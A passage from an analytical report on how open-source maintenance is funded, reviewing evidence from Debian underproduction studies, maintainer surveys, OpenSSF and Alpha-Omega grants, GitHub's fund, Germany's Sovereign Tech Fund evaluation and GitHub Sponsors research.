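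Reviewing all 730 packages would cost $73 million at the $100,000 per review that Behlendorf proposed after Log4Shell. Sending money to their maintainers would take some extra work, because only a third of the packages have a donation link, although 97 percent list a contact. The list is also uncertain, because both neglected libraries and finished ones that need no changes get low scores. The model leaves out use in private software, and it counts any project under an individual's account as having one maintainer, even if several people work on it.

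### Important packages with slow repairs

In *Underproduction*, Champion and Hill (2021) looked for packages in Debian, the Linux distribution, whose quality ranked lower than their importance. They call such packages underproduced. They measured quality by how quickly Debian's volunteers dealt with bug reports, allowing for the severity of each bug. They measured importance by counting installations across 201,484 computers whose owners had agreed to share that information.

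Champion and Hill ranked all 21,902 packages on both measures, with 1 as the lowest rank, and calculated

U = ln(importance rank ÷ quality rank)

A package that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality has a U of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the two ranks match, U is zero. Many packages had only a few bug reports, which made their quality uncertain, so Champion and Hill counted a package as underproduced only if the whole 95 percent range of likely values for U was above zero. At least 4,327 packages, a fifth of the total, met this test.

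Unlike OpenSSL, 19 of the 30 most underproduced packages were for desktop computers, including a program that manages power settings and another that records the screen. Some had serious bugs. But across Debian, volunteers fixed the most urgent bugs, including security problems, much faster than the rest. This suggests that they put the most dangerous bugs first, and that a long list of open bugs can exaggerate the risk to users.

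Because the method compares ranks, it can show that effort is in the wrong places but not that there is too little of it overall. If every package in Debian were repaired twice as fast, the ranks would stay the same and thousands of packages would still count as underproduced. The method also measures the work of Debian's packagers, who often don't write the software themselves. A bug counts as closed once a packager forwards it to the authors, so an exhausted author like Collin at xz could go unnoticed.

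### Whether more people means better upkeep

Packages with more contributors were not better maintained. In *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, Champion and Hill (2024) tested several possible causes of underproduction using data on about 6,500 Debian packages. In their fullest model, each additional person who had uploaded new versions of a package was associated with about 20 percent higher odds that it was underproduced. Having a team in charge made no clear difference. In the simplest model, each extra year of a package's age was associated with about 15 percent higher odds.

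Neglected packages may attract helpers, so the number of helpers may be a result of the neglect rather than its cause. Champion and Hill also found that the people working on bugs in underproduced packages were among the best connected in Debian. These experienced volunteers may have taken on too much work, or they may have stepped in after noticing a problem. Data from a single point in time can't show whether the neglect or the helpers came first.

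In *Engineering Formality and Software Risk in Debian Python Packages*, Gaughan, Champion and Hwang (2024) studied how 182 packages were organised. Packages with more formal structures were more likely to be underproduced, while those that gave developers more responsibility were less likely to be. Formal rules for managing work made no significant difference. These results aren't a reason to avoid a formal structure, since a project that has outgrown its maintainers may adopt one because it is struggling. Neither study measured money, but the results suggest that a funder can't assume that paying for more contributors or a new committee will speed up repairs.

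### What maintainers report about pay and quitting

Most of the evidence on maintainers' pay comes from surveys by organisations that pay them. Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60 percent were unpaid, the same share as a year earlier. This widely quoted figure includes the 16 percent of respondents who didn't want payment. The other 44 percent would have liked to be paid. Another 24 percent earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12 percent earned most or all of it.

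Tidelift's business depends on persuading companies that maintainers need to be paid, but its choice of survey respondents may have made maintainers look better paid than they are. *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 19 percent of respondents received income from Tidelift itself, which can't be true of maintainers in general. Only 3 percent had received money from open-source foundations and 1 percent from governments.

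The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, surveyed 536 people in spring 2024 to help design a fellowship for maintainers. Swillus (2024), in *What open source maintainers shared with us*, reports that 33 percent were unpaid but wanted pay, and about 30 percent were paid too little to live on. About 60 percent said such a fellowship would interest them, and people who hoped to apply had an extra reason to answer. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* uses the survey to argue for a larger public fund, and its summary table presents the 33 percent as the share of all maintainers who are unpaid.

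The two surveys' estimates of the share of maintainers who are unpaid and want to be paid differ by 11 percentage points. Their estimates of how many work alone differ more, with 31 percent in the Sovereign Tech Agency's survey and nearly half implied by Tidelift's figures for paid and unpaid maintainers. In both surveys, a large share of respondents wanted more pay than they get. Neither survey used a random sample, and no complete list of maintainers exists to draw one from, so neither gives a reliable figure for maintainers as a whole.

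In Tidelift's survey, 26 percent of paid maintainers worked alone, compared with 61 percent of unpaid maintainers. Grams acknowledges that pay may attract helpers, or that larger projects may attract both pay and helpers. Maintainers who earned most of their income from this work were also more likely to say they could prioritize fixing security flaws than those who earned only part of their income from it (64 percent against 36 percent). One would expect this if pay gives maintainers more time, but the finding relies on their own accounts of what pay lets them do.

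heise online's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that 22 percent of maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey had quit and 38 percent had considered it. Those who had quit still answered a survey of maintainers, so many of them had probably given up one project and kept another. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists the reasons people gave in a Tidelift survey with almost identical results. Other priorities in life and work came first, at 54 percent, followed by loss of interest (51 percent), burnout (44 percent) and too little pay (38 percent). A salary could make maintenance a priority too, but it seems less likely to bring back someone who has lost interest.

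The psychologist Miranda Heath studied burnout in more depth in a 2025 report for Sentry's Open Source Pledge campaign. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, she reviewed academic research and 57 texts from the open-source community, and interviewed seven developers. In her account, burnout becomes more likely when work takes more energy than pay, recognition and colleagues' support restore. This fits Collin's messages about xz. Seven interviews are too few to show how common burnout is, and the report's 73 percent figure is for software developers in general who experience it at some point in their careers, not for open-source maintainers.

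### What companies report spending

Companies put far more into open source than appears on maintainers' donation pages. In summer 2024, GitHub and the Linux Foundation worked with Harvard researchers to survey organisations about their investment (Carter and Woodward, 2024, *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*). ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions in ecosystem* reports an estimated total of $7.7 billion a year, with a median of $520,600 per organisation. Staff time made up 86 percent of the investment. The total is extrapolated from 159 organisations that supplied usable figures, so it could be a long way off.

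If the estimate is roughly right, companies spend more on open source each year than the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the widely used code once. That makes a general shortage of money less plausible. But most of the investment is work by companies' own staff, who may be adding features their employer needs, and none of it necessarily goes to a library like xz.

A newer survey, Boysel and Lawson's *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution* (2026), gathered 567 responses in late 2025. Among the respondents' organisations, 28 percent used open-source software without contributing anything. For most types of software, far more organisations depended on the software than contributed to it. Programming languages and the software that runs them were called critical to their business by 53 percent, but only 17 percent contributed to any. For operating systems, the figures were 59 and 29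 percent.

Companies also pay to fix shared code without sharing the fixes. In the same survey, 45 percent kept private versions of open-source components, often to add custom features but sometimes to add security patches or meet compliance rules. On average, those organisations had 86 private versions and spent 5,160 hours updating them each time they brought out a release. Some of the changes would be no use to anyone else, but when a company keeps a security patch private, other users remain exposed to a problem the company has already fixed.

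Boysel and Lawson work for the Linux Foundation, which recruited many respondents through its own members and subscribers and added others from a commercial panel, so their sample probably includes too many contributors. At least 6 percent of respondents also contradicted themselves, saying that their organisation contributed nothing and then picking a type of code it contributed. The average organisation, with 2,850 employees, supposedly gave about 155,000 hours a year, equivalent to around 80 full-time staff. A few very large contributors could raise the average that far, as could respondents who misunderstood the question.

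Respondents reported benefits worth 3.6 times the cost of contributing code and 4.8 times the cost of joining a foundation. The Linux Foundation sells memberships, so it benefits from the second figure. Both figures are average returns, so they don't show whether a company would gain by contributing more. It can get a lot from its first few contributions and nothing from the next one. If further contributions did return this much, companies would have a selfish reason to make them, and their failure to do so would owe more to ignorance or internal obstacles than to free riding.

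### Why some heavily used projects lose their maintainers

The Linux Foundation's own projects include some of the best-funded shared software. Boysel and Lawson estimate that the 100 largest contributors put $3.9 billion into 385 of these projects between 2018 and 2025, or nearly $1.3 million a year per project. Code made up 84 percent of the spending, and five organisations accounted for 37 percent. Similarly, many of the organisations that call Linux systems critical contribute nothing to them, but a few companies with a lot at stake keep the kernel supplied with engineers.

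Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, is another of the Linux Foundation's major projects. One of its components, Ingress NGINX, directs incoming web traffic to the right program. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire this component, with no security fixes after March 2026. For years, only one or two people had developed it, in the evenings and at weekends. They had announced a plan to replace it in 2024 but still attracted little help. In January 2026 Kubernetes' leaders estimated that about half of all systems of this kind relied on it.

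libxml2, a library that reads the data format XML, is part of operating systems and web browsers. Its volunteer maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was spending several hours a week on security reports. In June 2025 he announced that he would treat them like any other bug and no longer keep them secret until a fix was ready. He stepped down that September.

*Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports from a workshop of 24 researchers and practitioners that experts often look for a foundation's backing when they judge whether a project will last, particularly if the project is small and has little data of its own. Ingress NGINX had that backing and belonged to a project with wealthy sponsors, but it still depended on people's spare time, so money for a large project doesn't necessarily reach every part of it.

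A better explanation may be whether companies need the software to change. A processor maker has to get support for each new model into the Linux kernel, so it employs people who know the kernel well and can also review other people's work. libxml2 already reads XML, and most of its users only want it to keep working. They have no feature to pay for, so they have no engineer on the project when its maintainer leaves. OpenSSL's contracts before Heartbleed followed the same pattern.

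A project's retirement doesn't always mean that its users paid too little. Ingress NGINX had competitors, and moving to one of them may cost users less in the long run than repairing an old design. But each user has to switch separately, and those who don't will be running software that nobody fixes.

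## What the Open Source Security Foundation and similar funds report

On 24 April 2014, 17 days after Heartbleed was disclosed, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a shared fund for neglected software. According to eWeek, the foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, had asked companies for $100,000 a year each for three years. Thirteen agreed at first, for a total of $3.9 million, and five more joined by the end of May. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) gives the new total, which is exactly $300,000 for each of the 18 companies. The next year, eWeek (2015) put the pledges at roughly $5.5 million, so they had almost stopped growing within two months of Heartbleed.

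The first grants went to OpenSSL, the login program OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol project, whose software keeps computers' clocks in step. The Linux Foundation (2014) said the fund would pay for full-time fellowships, audits, testing equipment and travel, and would replace "reactive, crisis-driven responses" with planned support. It eventually listed grants to 11 projects totalling about $1.6 million, a third of it for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL money paid two developers' salaries, so it covered routine maintenance as well as the clean-up after Heartbleed.

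Nicko van Someren, who ran the fund, told Linux Magazine in 2017 that it paid for some maintenance but "would rather pay for work that has long-term value" (*The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*). Applicants had to set out milestones, and could lose their grants if they missed them or if the fund's priorities changed. These rules are sensible for a small fund, but they suit work that has an end better than maintenance, which has to continue even when there is no progress to report.

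The fund's results were mixed. OpenSSL's developers told van Someren that they had moved on from emergencies and could work on new features again. The fund also supported both the Network Time Protocol project and NTPsec, a hostile fork of it, and renewed neither grant for 2017. Linux Magazine argued that the funding had left two rival projects instead of one and had done little about the shortage of money and staff. Van Someren said the fund had more work to do than it could afford. OpenSSF replaced the fund in August 2020.

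### A $150 million plan and $30 million in pledges

OpenSSF gets most of its money from members' fees. In October 2021, two months before Log4Shell, large technology companies committed $10 million a year to it. After Log4Shell, the White House called a meeting of companies and open-source foundations in January 2022, and in May OpenSSF published *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022), which experts had drafted in a few weeks. It proposed ten areas of work, costing $68.4 million in the first year and $79.5 million in the second. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged over $30 million, about a fifth of the two-year total, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* (2022).

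The budgets were rough. OpenSSF allowed for an error of 50 percent in either direction and priced technical staff at $300,000 a year each. Fifteen months later, OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023) described what it had achieved so far:

| Area of work | Two-year budget | Position in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside code reviews, with repairs | $53 million | Reviews of several projects, including SLF4J and Symfony |
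| Scanning tools and expert help | $26 million | New fuzz-testing tools; wider scanning still planned |
| Digital signatures | $17 million | Over 17,000 projects using Sigstore |
| Training | $8 million | 20,019 developers enrolled |
| Public dashboard of risks | $7.4 million | A prototype |
| Emergency response team | $5.75 million | Still a proposal |

OpenSSF made the most progress where it could build on existing work, such as its courses and its signing service, Sigstore. It seems to have fallen furthest behind on code reviews, the largest item in the budget, which need a new payment for every project. The plan called for 50 reviews in the first year and 200 in the second, and the brief names about half a dozen. One of these, the SLF4J review, was among the eight that Google had announced in September 2021, before the plan existed. Two funders can both truthfully report supporting the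 same review, so anyone adding up their reports would count it twice.

The brief mentions "headwinds" but not how much of the $30 million had arrived. Nearly four years after Log4Shell, Aeva Black, who had led open-source security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised". That claim is hard to check because the pledges included services, infrastructure and staff as well as money, so a company can say it has kept its pledge without making a payment that outsiders could trace.

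### What each kind of support pays for

OpenSSF had 117 member organisations by early 2026. Their fees support its staff, working groups and shared tools. In 2025 its technical council gave $660,000 to 14 of OpenSSF's own technical initiatives. Little of this money therefore goes to the maintainers of ordinary libraries.

Most of the larger grants to outside projects come from Alpha-Omega, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have funded since 2022. Some of these grants pay for audits. In 2023, Alpha-Omega granted OpenSSL $127,000, or about $400 an hour, for eight engineer-weeks of work by the security company Trail of Bits. Audit grants don't pay for routine maintenance, and an audit can add to that work, because the maintainers have to check each finding and fix the code. The Mobilization Plan quotes Google's Eric Brewer on defects: "we usually struggle to get them fixed". The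 plan therefore budgeted more than $200,000 per project, to cover repairs as well as the review.

Alpha-Omega also pays for security engineers who work within a project or programming-language community, such as one who worked at the Python Software Foundation from 2023. In May 2026 it expanded this into a scheme called Security Engineers in Residence. An organisation such as the Rust Foundation hires each engineer on contract with a grant from Alpha-Omega. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, the scheme has 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems, including PHP, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. They sort incoming reports, help write fixes and coordinate releases. This work covers only the security part of maintenance. Alpha-Omega funds it for six months at a time and has renewed the funding once.

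Shared tools cost less per project because one team can serve thousands of them. Scorecard automatically scores a project's security practices, such as whether somebody reviews code changes. A company can use it to see which of its dependencies look risky, but someone else has to improve them. Sigstore lets developers sign a release so that users can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. OpenSSF's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) counted 62,618 projects using Sigstore. The Mobilization Plan aimed for 1,000 of the 10,000 most important components to have signed releases, but a count of all users doesn't show whether that goal was met. A signature also wouldn't have exposed the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was authorised to publish releases and could have signed them.

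Security tools also need upkeep. In 2024 OpenSSF reported that Allstar, which helps organisations apply Scorecard's checks to their own code, was protecting 42,361 repositories. Allstar's community-hosted version closed in August 2026, according to OpenSSF's newsletter.

Training is the cheapest kind of support per person reached. OpenSSF's free courses had nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025, but enrolling doesn't mean finishing a course or writing safer code afterwards. A course may help a maintainer avoid mistakes, but it takes time they could have spent on repairs, and OpenSSF doesn't normally pay for that time.

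### Counting audits, repairs and findings

Alpha-Omega invested $5.8 million in 14 projects in 2025, an average of about $414,000 each, and completed over 60 "security audits and engagements", according to OpenSSF (2026). OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also combines the two. Neither source gives a separate count of audits or defines an engagement, which might be a month of work or a single meeting.

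OpenSSF separately credits "focused security engagements" with 52 fixed vulnerabilities and five new fuzz-testing setups. It doesn't say whether these are the same engagements, how serious the flaws were, or whether the projects' developers would have found them anyway, so dividing $5.8 million by 52 wouldn't give a meaningful cost per repair.

Alpha-Omega reports larger numbers for the engineers in residence but uses a looser measure. It expects them to handle about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 per engineer per week. It extrapolated this from surveys in which the engineers described two weeks of their own work, and says the figure is a projection, not an audited total. A finding counts if the engineer "validated, triaged or remediated" it, so rejecting a mistaken report counts as much as repairing a dangerous flaw. Rejecting mistaken reports can save maintainers time, but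 it reduces risk much less than repairing dangerous flaws.

All these records come from the funders or the organisations they pay. They are good evidence that the funders made grants and people did the work, but poor evidence of how much safer the software became. Alpha-Omega's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) says that its grant recipients "have all established a sustainable culture of security". A 100 percent success rate is hard to accept without a stated test that a recipient could have failed.

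The funders also often choose projects that have a foundation able to sign a contract and manage an employee. Such projects might have improved without a grant, and none of the figures compares funded projects with similar unfunded ones. A neglected library with one maintainer is less likely to have anyone free to apply, so the reports may show the effect of funding on fairly well-organised projects.

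Outsiders have struggled to find out more. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* examined all 24 grants listed on OpenSSF's website in November 2024 and 44 from the Sovereign Tech Agency. Most of the grant descriptions were a few short paragraphs at best, and OpenSSF's tended to be shorter. The study sorted the grants by type of software, such as operating systems or encryption libraries, but concluded that neither security nor a project's long-term survival fully explained the funders' choices.

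### GitHub's $10,000 course

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, designed its Secure Open Source Fund differently. The fund, launched in November 2024, gives each project $10,000 and puts its maintainers through three weeks of security training. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* puts the payment at about $500 an hour, which implies some 20 hours of work. Several maintainers said a longer programme would have been too much for them.

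By the end of its third session, the fund had paid $1.38 million to 138 projects, an average of $10,000 each, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*. Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in 2025, about 41 times as much per project. That money would have paid for 580 places on GitHub's course. The better use depends on what the project lacks. A maintainer who has never written a plan for handling security reports can write one in three weeks, but $10,000 won't pay for someone to deal with the reports that arrive over the following year.

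Log4j's team took part and produced a new threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. A threat model written in 2013 might have prevented Log4Shell at little cost, but only if whoever wrote it had thought of the danger in lookups.

GitHub reports results in more detail than OpenSSF does, though not always consistently. It says the first 71 projects "remediated over 1,100 vulnerabilities" found by CodeQL, its own scanning tool. For a later period it counts "alerts", a more accurate term because a scanner's warning can be false. It also gives $1.38 million both as the total paid to the 138 projects and as the "commitments, credits, and contributions" it received from partners in 2025.

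Some of its measures partly reflect how much projects use GitHub's products. In the third session, 99 percent of projects finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. Those features may well protect users, but a project that relied on another company's scanner would score lower on this measure without being less safe. The count of 191 newly published vulnerabilities is even harder to interpret, because a rise can mean that people have started looking for them, as happened with OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

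### Tools, compliance and maintainers

These programmes include little like the monthly cheques that Kamp thinks companies should simply send maintainers. None of the Mobilization Plan's ten areas was routine maintenance. The plan did offer maintainers cash for passing a security course, an average of $1,000 each for 200 developers a year. This would have totalled $200,000, or about 0.3 percent of the first year's budget.

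Some of the spending also serves companies that must meet official standards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Amazon helped the developers of an encryption library for the Rust language adopt an algorithm that met US federal standards, so that regulated businesses could use the library. The work resembles the certification that defence agencies bought from OpenSSL before Heartbleed. It may do more good because it moves companies to a language that prevents many memory errors, but Amazon and its customers clearly benefit from it.

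In OpenSSF's defense, its Mobilization Plan says that every investment should give maintainers something of value, and it warns against rules that add to their unpaid work. It also says that most projects can't afford an audit. Behlendorf's point about Log4j applies too, since higher pay would not give employed developers their managers' permission to work on security. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, defends the focus on package registries, the sites where programmers download libraries, because every project on a registry inherits its improvements.

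Robinson's point holds for attacks on the registry or on a maintainer's account, but not for mistakes in the code. A well-protected registry would still have delivered Log4j's faulty feature. Tools can also go unused. David Nalley, now at AWS, told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the programs his team tried to rewrite in safer languages "did not see [significant] adoption". Linux distributions objected that the new version of sudo, which controls administrators' access, had too many dependencies, and the team had to redo it.

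According to OpenSSF, the registries depend on a small set of donors whose gifts don't grow with demand. The money for engineers in residence is a partial concession to the critics, because it pays for people's time. When the funders announced their largest recent gift, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem of AI-generated reports and that maintainers needed active help sorting them.

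### Whether giving fades after an incident

Donors have given in bursts. The Core Infrastructure Initiative collected most of its pledges within eight weeks of Heartbleed and was short of money three years later. Publicity brought in money even faster for GnuPG, a program for encrypting email and verifying software. The initiative granted it $60,000 in January 2015. The next month, news got out that its maintainer, Werner Koch, had been going broke, and within about a week he raised more than $100,000, with help from Facebook and Stripe, according to the Linux Foundation. The earlier grant evidently didn't deter new donors, but they gave because of Koch's story rather than GnuPG's importance, which had been just as great the year before.

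After Log4Shell, staff time for open-source security seems to have declined more than funding. Black says several large companies began moving developers from open-source security to AI tools soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the Mobilization Plan, including most of the Microsoft experts Black had worked with. Microsoft didn't dispute the account but said it remained deeply involved, and Google said it was still investing substantially. Nalley said AWS was spending more than it had after Log4Shell, though on different things, because some of its early investments had disappointed. These replies don't contradict Black, since a company can raise its donations while reassigning its engineers.

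Alpha-Omega's grant-making shows no sign of slowing. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). It spent $5.8 million of that in 2025, which leaves an average of less than $5 million a year for 2022 to 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google's parent company owns Google DeepMind, so the money came from five corporate groups. They were responding to a surge of AI-assisted vulnerability reports, so this may be the start of another burst of funding. It is too early to tell whether they will keep giving at this rate.

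Government funding has been no steadier. The Biden administration pledged $11 million for open-source security in August 2024, five months after the discovery of the xz backdoor. Black said in 2025 that the government was not keeping that promise.

### Why companies give at all

Olson's theory partly explains why companies give to these funds when they could leave the expense to others. A few donors have an enormous amount at stake. A flaw in Linux or OpenSSL can affect a large share of AWS's customers at once, and $100,000 a year is a trivial sum for Amazon. The theory also predicts that such donors will give much less than would be best for everyone. The companies paid for at most a fifth of the Mobilization Plan, which is consistent with that prediction, although the plan was a wish list and not an estimate of the right amount.

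Donors also get private benefits, the selective incentives that Olson described. Each company in the Core Infrastructure Initiative received a seat on the committee that chose which projects to fund. AWS has a seat on OpenSSF's governing board. It also gives open-source projects credits to spend on its cloud computers. OpenSSF's *Empowering Open Source Security with Scalable Infrastructure* (2026), by an AWS manager, describes how the programming tool Gradle used these credits to move its testing from dedicated servers to AWS. The credits help Gradle and may cost AWS much less than their face value. They also leave Gradle dependent on AWS, so it would be expensive for Gradle if the credits ended.

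A pooled fund makes it easier for companies to give money and for developers to accept it. Zemlin asked every company for the same amount, so each knew what its competitors were paying, and any company that refused would have been conspicuous. Van Someren's fund found that developers who would turn down money from a single company may accept it from a neutral foundation.

The AI companies have a more specific motive, because their models have made it easy to find flaws and maintainers are struggling with the resulting reports. Stormy Peters of AWS acknowledged in the March announcement that advanced models were creating these challenges, and said the models could also help solve them. By funding the clean-up, the companies help with work that their products create for others. They may also hope to avoid blame or regulation, though none of them gave that as a reason. All their tools run on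 open-source code too, so they have a lot to lose as ordinary users.

Black says CISA's public advocacy helped open-source experts inside technology companies persuade their employers to keep their promises. This outside pressure largely disappeared after the Trump administration made cuts at the agency and its specialists left, though CISA says it remains "laser-focused" on the subject. Jack Cable, another former CISA adviser, said many other companies had never committed anything because they still didn't recognise how much they benefited from open-source software.

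## Statistical studies of what funding changes

Comparing funded projects with unfunded ones doesn't show what the money changed, because funders don't choose at random. If they favour well-run projects, the funded group will look healthier even if the money achieves nothing, whereas favouring projects in trouble can make useful grants look like failures.

A method called difference-in-differences reduces this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose a funded project goes from 20 code changes a month to 35, while similar unfunded projects go from 30 to 38. The funded project gained 15 and the others gained 8, so the estimated effect of the grant is 7 more changes a month. This is correct only if the funded project would also have gained 8 without the grant. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more believable if activity in both groups rose and fell together for years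 before the grant.

When no single unfunded project is a good match, the synthetic control method builds one from a weighted mix of several. If a funded project's activity had long stayed close to the average of unfunded projects A and B, their average after the grant date is the estimate of what it would have done without the grant. If A then has 20 changes a month and B has 40, the estimate is 30, and a funded project with 45 has gained 15. The estimate can still be wrong if something else happens to the funded project at the same time, such as a second grant or the arrival of a new maintainer.

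### Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund

The German economy ministry set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022. It pays for maintenance and development through contracts that start at €50,000, have no upper limit and last 6 to 24 months. Since November 2024 it has been part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, which also runs a fellowship for maintainers and a programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *Building a Method*, Domenech Burin puts the fund's spending at €39 million for more than 110 projects, an average of less than €355,000 each.

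*Measuring the Invisible*, which Domenech Burin published in June 2026, estimates what this money changed at four of the first projects to receive it. The four projects have 12 repositories (stores of code and its history) between them. Five belong to PyPI, the Python package site, three to the programming language Fortran, and three to RubyGems, whose volunteers had to wait for a weekend to repair a security flaw in 2013. The last belongs to curl, a data-transfer tool whose library has over 20 billion installations. PyPI's contract was mainly for new features, while curl's included clearing 122 known bugs.

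For comparison, Domenech Burin selected 62 unfunded repositories from a list of a million important open-source projects. They resembled the funded ones in how many other packages relied on them, how popular they were on GitHub and whether a private company owned them. She used a version of the synthetic control method that allows for several funded repositories whose contracts began on different dates. It finds patterns that the unfunded repositories share, measures how closely each funded one followed those patterns before its contract, and projects them forward to estimate what would have happened without funding.

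The model estimates each effect as a difference in logarithms, δ, which converts to a percentage change of 100 × (e^δ − 1). For commits, which are recorded changes to the code, δ is 0.891, so the estimated rise is 144 percent. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if funding had no effect.

| Count per quarter | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
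| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Merged changes | +176% | 0.040 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Proposed changes | +138% | 0.038 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The first four effects are statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and the other three are not. The ranges of likely values are wide, and Domenech Burin advises treating the estimates as signs of the effect's direction rather than its exact size. Testing seven outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. A strict correction divides 0.05 by seven, lowering the threshold to about 0.007. The effects on commits and new issues would still be significant, but those on merged and proposed changes would not.

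Domenech Burin concludes that the money got existing developers to do more, but finds no evidence that it brought in new ones or cleared the backlog faster. The backlog result is uncertain, because the best estimate is that closed issues also more than doubled, but the data are too noisy to rule out no change. The best estimate for releases is a fall of almost half, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Developers in the middle of a large redesign may reasonably put off a release, but most users don't get a fix until a release includes it.

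The rise in new issues could mean that more people are trying the software and reporting what they find, or that problems are piling up. Domenech Burin adds that AI-generated reports have made this count harder to interpret.

An increase in commits is also close to what the contracts paid for, since developers who are paid to fix 122 bugs will record many changes as they work. The result is still useful because it suggests the grants led to work, unlike the $5,000 that ScrewTurn Wiki's developer left unspent. None of the seven outcomes measures security, so the result doesn't show whether the software became safer.

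The sample is also small. Repositories in the same project may share people and plans, so the twelve repositories are closer to four independent cases. The paper also reports 54 quarters of pre-funding data starting in 2015, but at most 46 quarters had passed between then and its publication, so part of its description of the data must be wrong. Domenech Burin works for the agency whose programme she evaluated, but she published her code and reported the disappointing results as well as the good ones.

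### Choosing a fairer comparison

The 62 comparison repositories may differ from the funded ones in ways the matching didn't cover, such as how vulnerable the code was or where the project was in its life cycle. Domenech Burin would have preferred to use projects the agency had shortlisted but couldn't afford to fund. Those projects, however, had not agreed to let researchers use their data.

Domenech Burin writes in *Building a Method* that randomised experiments are unlikely, because the agency chooses projects using its own expertise and has a limited budget. But a limited budget could make an experiment easier. Staff could still use their expertise to find 40 suitable projects and, if they could pay for only 20, choose those by lottery. The 20 that missed out would make a fair comparison group.

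The agency would also have to decide what to measure at each project. Closed bugs are a sensible measure for curl, but the RubyGems contract aimed to make maintainers' lives easier, which a count of bugs barely measures. Bug reports may be on GitHub, on a rival site or in a private system. The agency built a tool to track security practices by searching a project's code history for the dates when each one appeared or disappeared.

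Interviews with maintainers can provide explanations for changes that are missing from the statistics, but maintainers may hesitate to criticise an organisation that pays them. Much of the data for these evaluations comes from Ecosyste.ms, which Domenech Burin says is underfunded and depends on a single maintainer.

### What developers did after getting sponsors

GitHub Sponsors started in May 2019. It is the donation scheme through which Log4j's Ralph Goers gained and then lost most of his donors. Developers can use the money however they like, so the scheme is a better test than a contract of how people respond to being paid without conditions.

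In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023), Conti, Gupta and colleagues studied about 100,000 GitHub users and found that after GitHub Sponsors launched, developers who signed up for it created 54 percent more new repositories than comparable developers who didn't. This figure doesn't exactly measure the effect of joining, because the data didn't show when each person joined. The study treats everyone who had signed up by June 2022 as a participant from May 2019. Someone who became much more active in 2021, and only then looked for sponsors, would count as a participant from the start, so part of the increase may have led people to join rather than resulted from joining.

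Conti and colleagues then compared developers who had signed up and found a sponsor with others who had signed up but found none. After a first sponsorship, developers created 16 percent fewer new repositories, according to the paper. (Its estimate of −0.152 on a logarithmic scale converts to 14 percent.) The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it less likely that the sponsored developers were just slowing down after a busy spell. A graph in *Open-Source Software Creators*, a summary from NBER, the economics institute that published the paper, shows a drop about 50 percent larger after ten months than after six.

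But starting repositories is different from maintaining them, so a developer who stops launching side projects and repairs an old library instead would count as less productive in this study. The clearest drop was in repositories that nobody had copied to build on, so users may not have lost much.

Commits are a better measure of upkeep. Conti and colleagues report no significant change in commits, but their estimate is consistent with anything from a 26 percent fall to a 24 percent rise. Sponsored developers opened about 8 percent fewer issues, which may mean they spent less time reporting problems.

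Medappa, Tunc and Li (2023), in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, looked more directly at maintenance. They also used difference-in-differences, and found that sponsorship led developers to review more proposed changes, while the number they proposed themselves stayed the same. OpenSSL's and xz's maintainers had too little time for reviewing, among other jobs. The extra reviewing may have displaced other activity, because the same developers posted fewer questions and answers on the forum Stack Overflow. The study concerns people who listed themselves for sponsorship, so the hope of money may explain some of the change. A count of reviews also doesn't measure how careful they were.

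A third study, *Who, What, Why and How?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021), collected data on 8,028 developers who had signed up and found hardly any effect. Developers made slightly more commits in the 15 days after a sponsorship than in the 15 days before. The effect size was about 0.02, which means that a randomly chosen "after" count was higher than a randomly chosen "before" count only about two percentage points more often than it was lower. Over the following six months, commits declined slightly. The study had no comparison group of developers without sponsors, so the decline might have happened anyway.

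These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different activities. Developers could have started fewer projects and reviewed more of other people's changes while writing about as much code as before. A funder who wants better maintenance might welcome that shift. But this explanation is a guess, because no study tracked all these activities in the same people.

### Whether payment weakens a developer's own motivation

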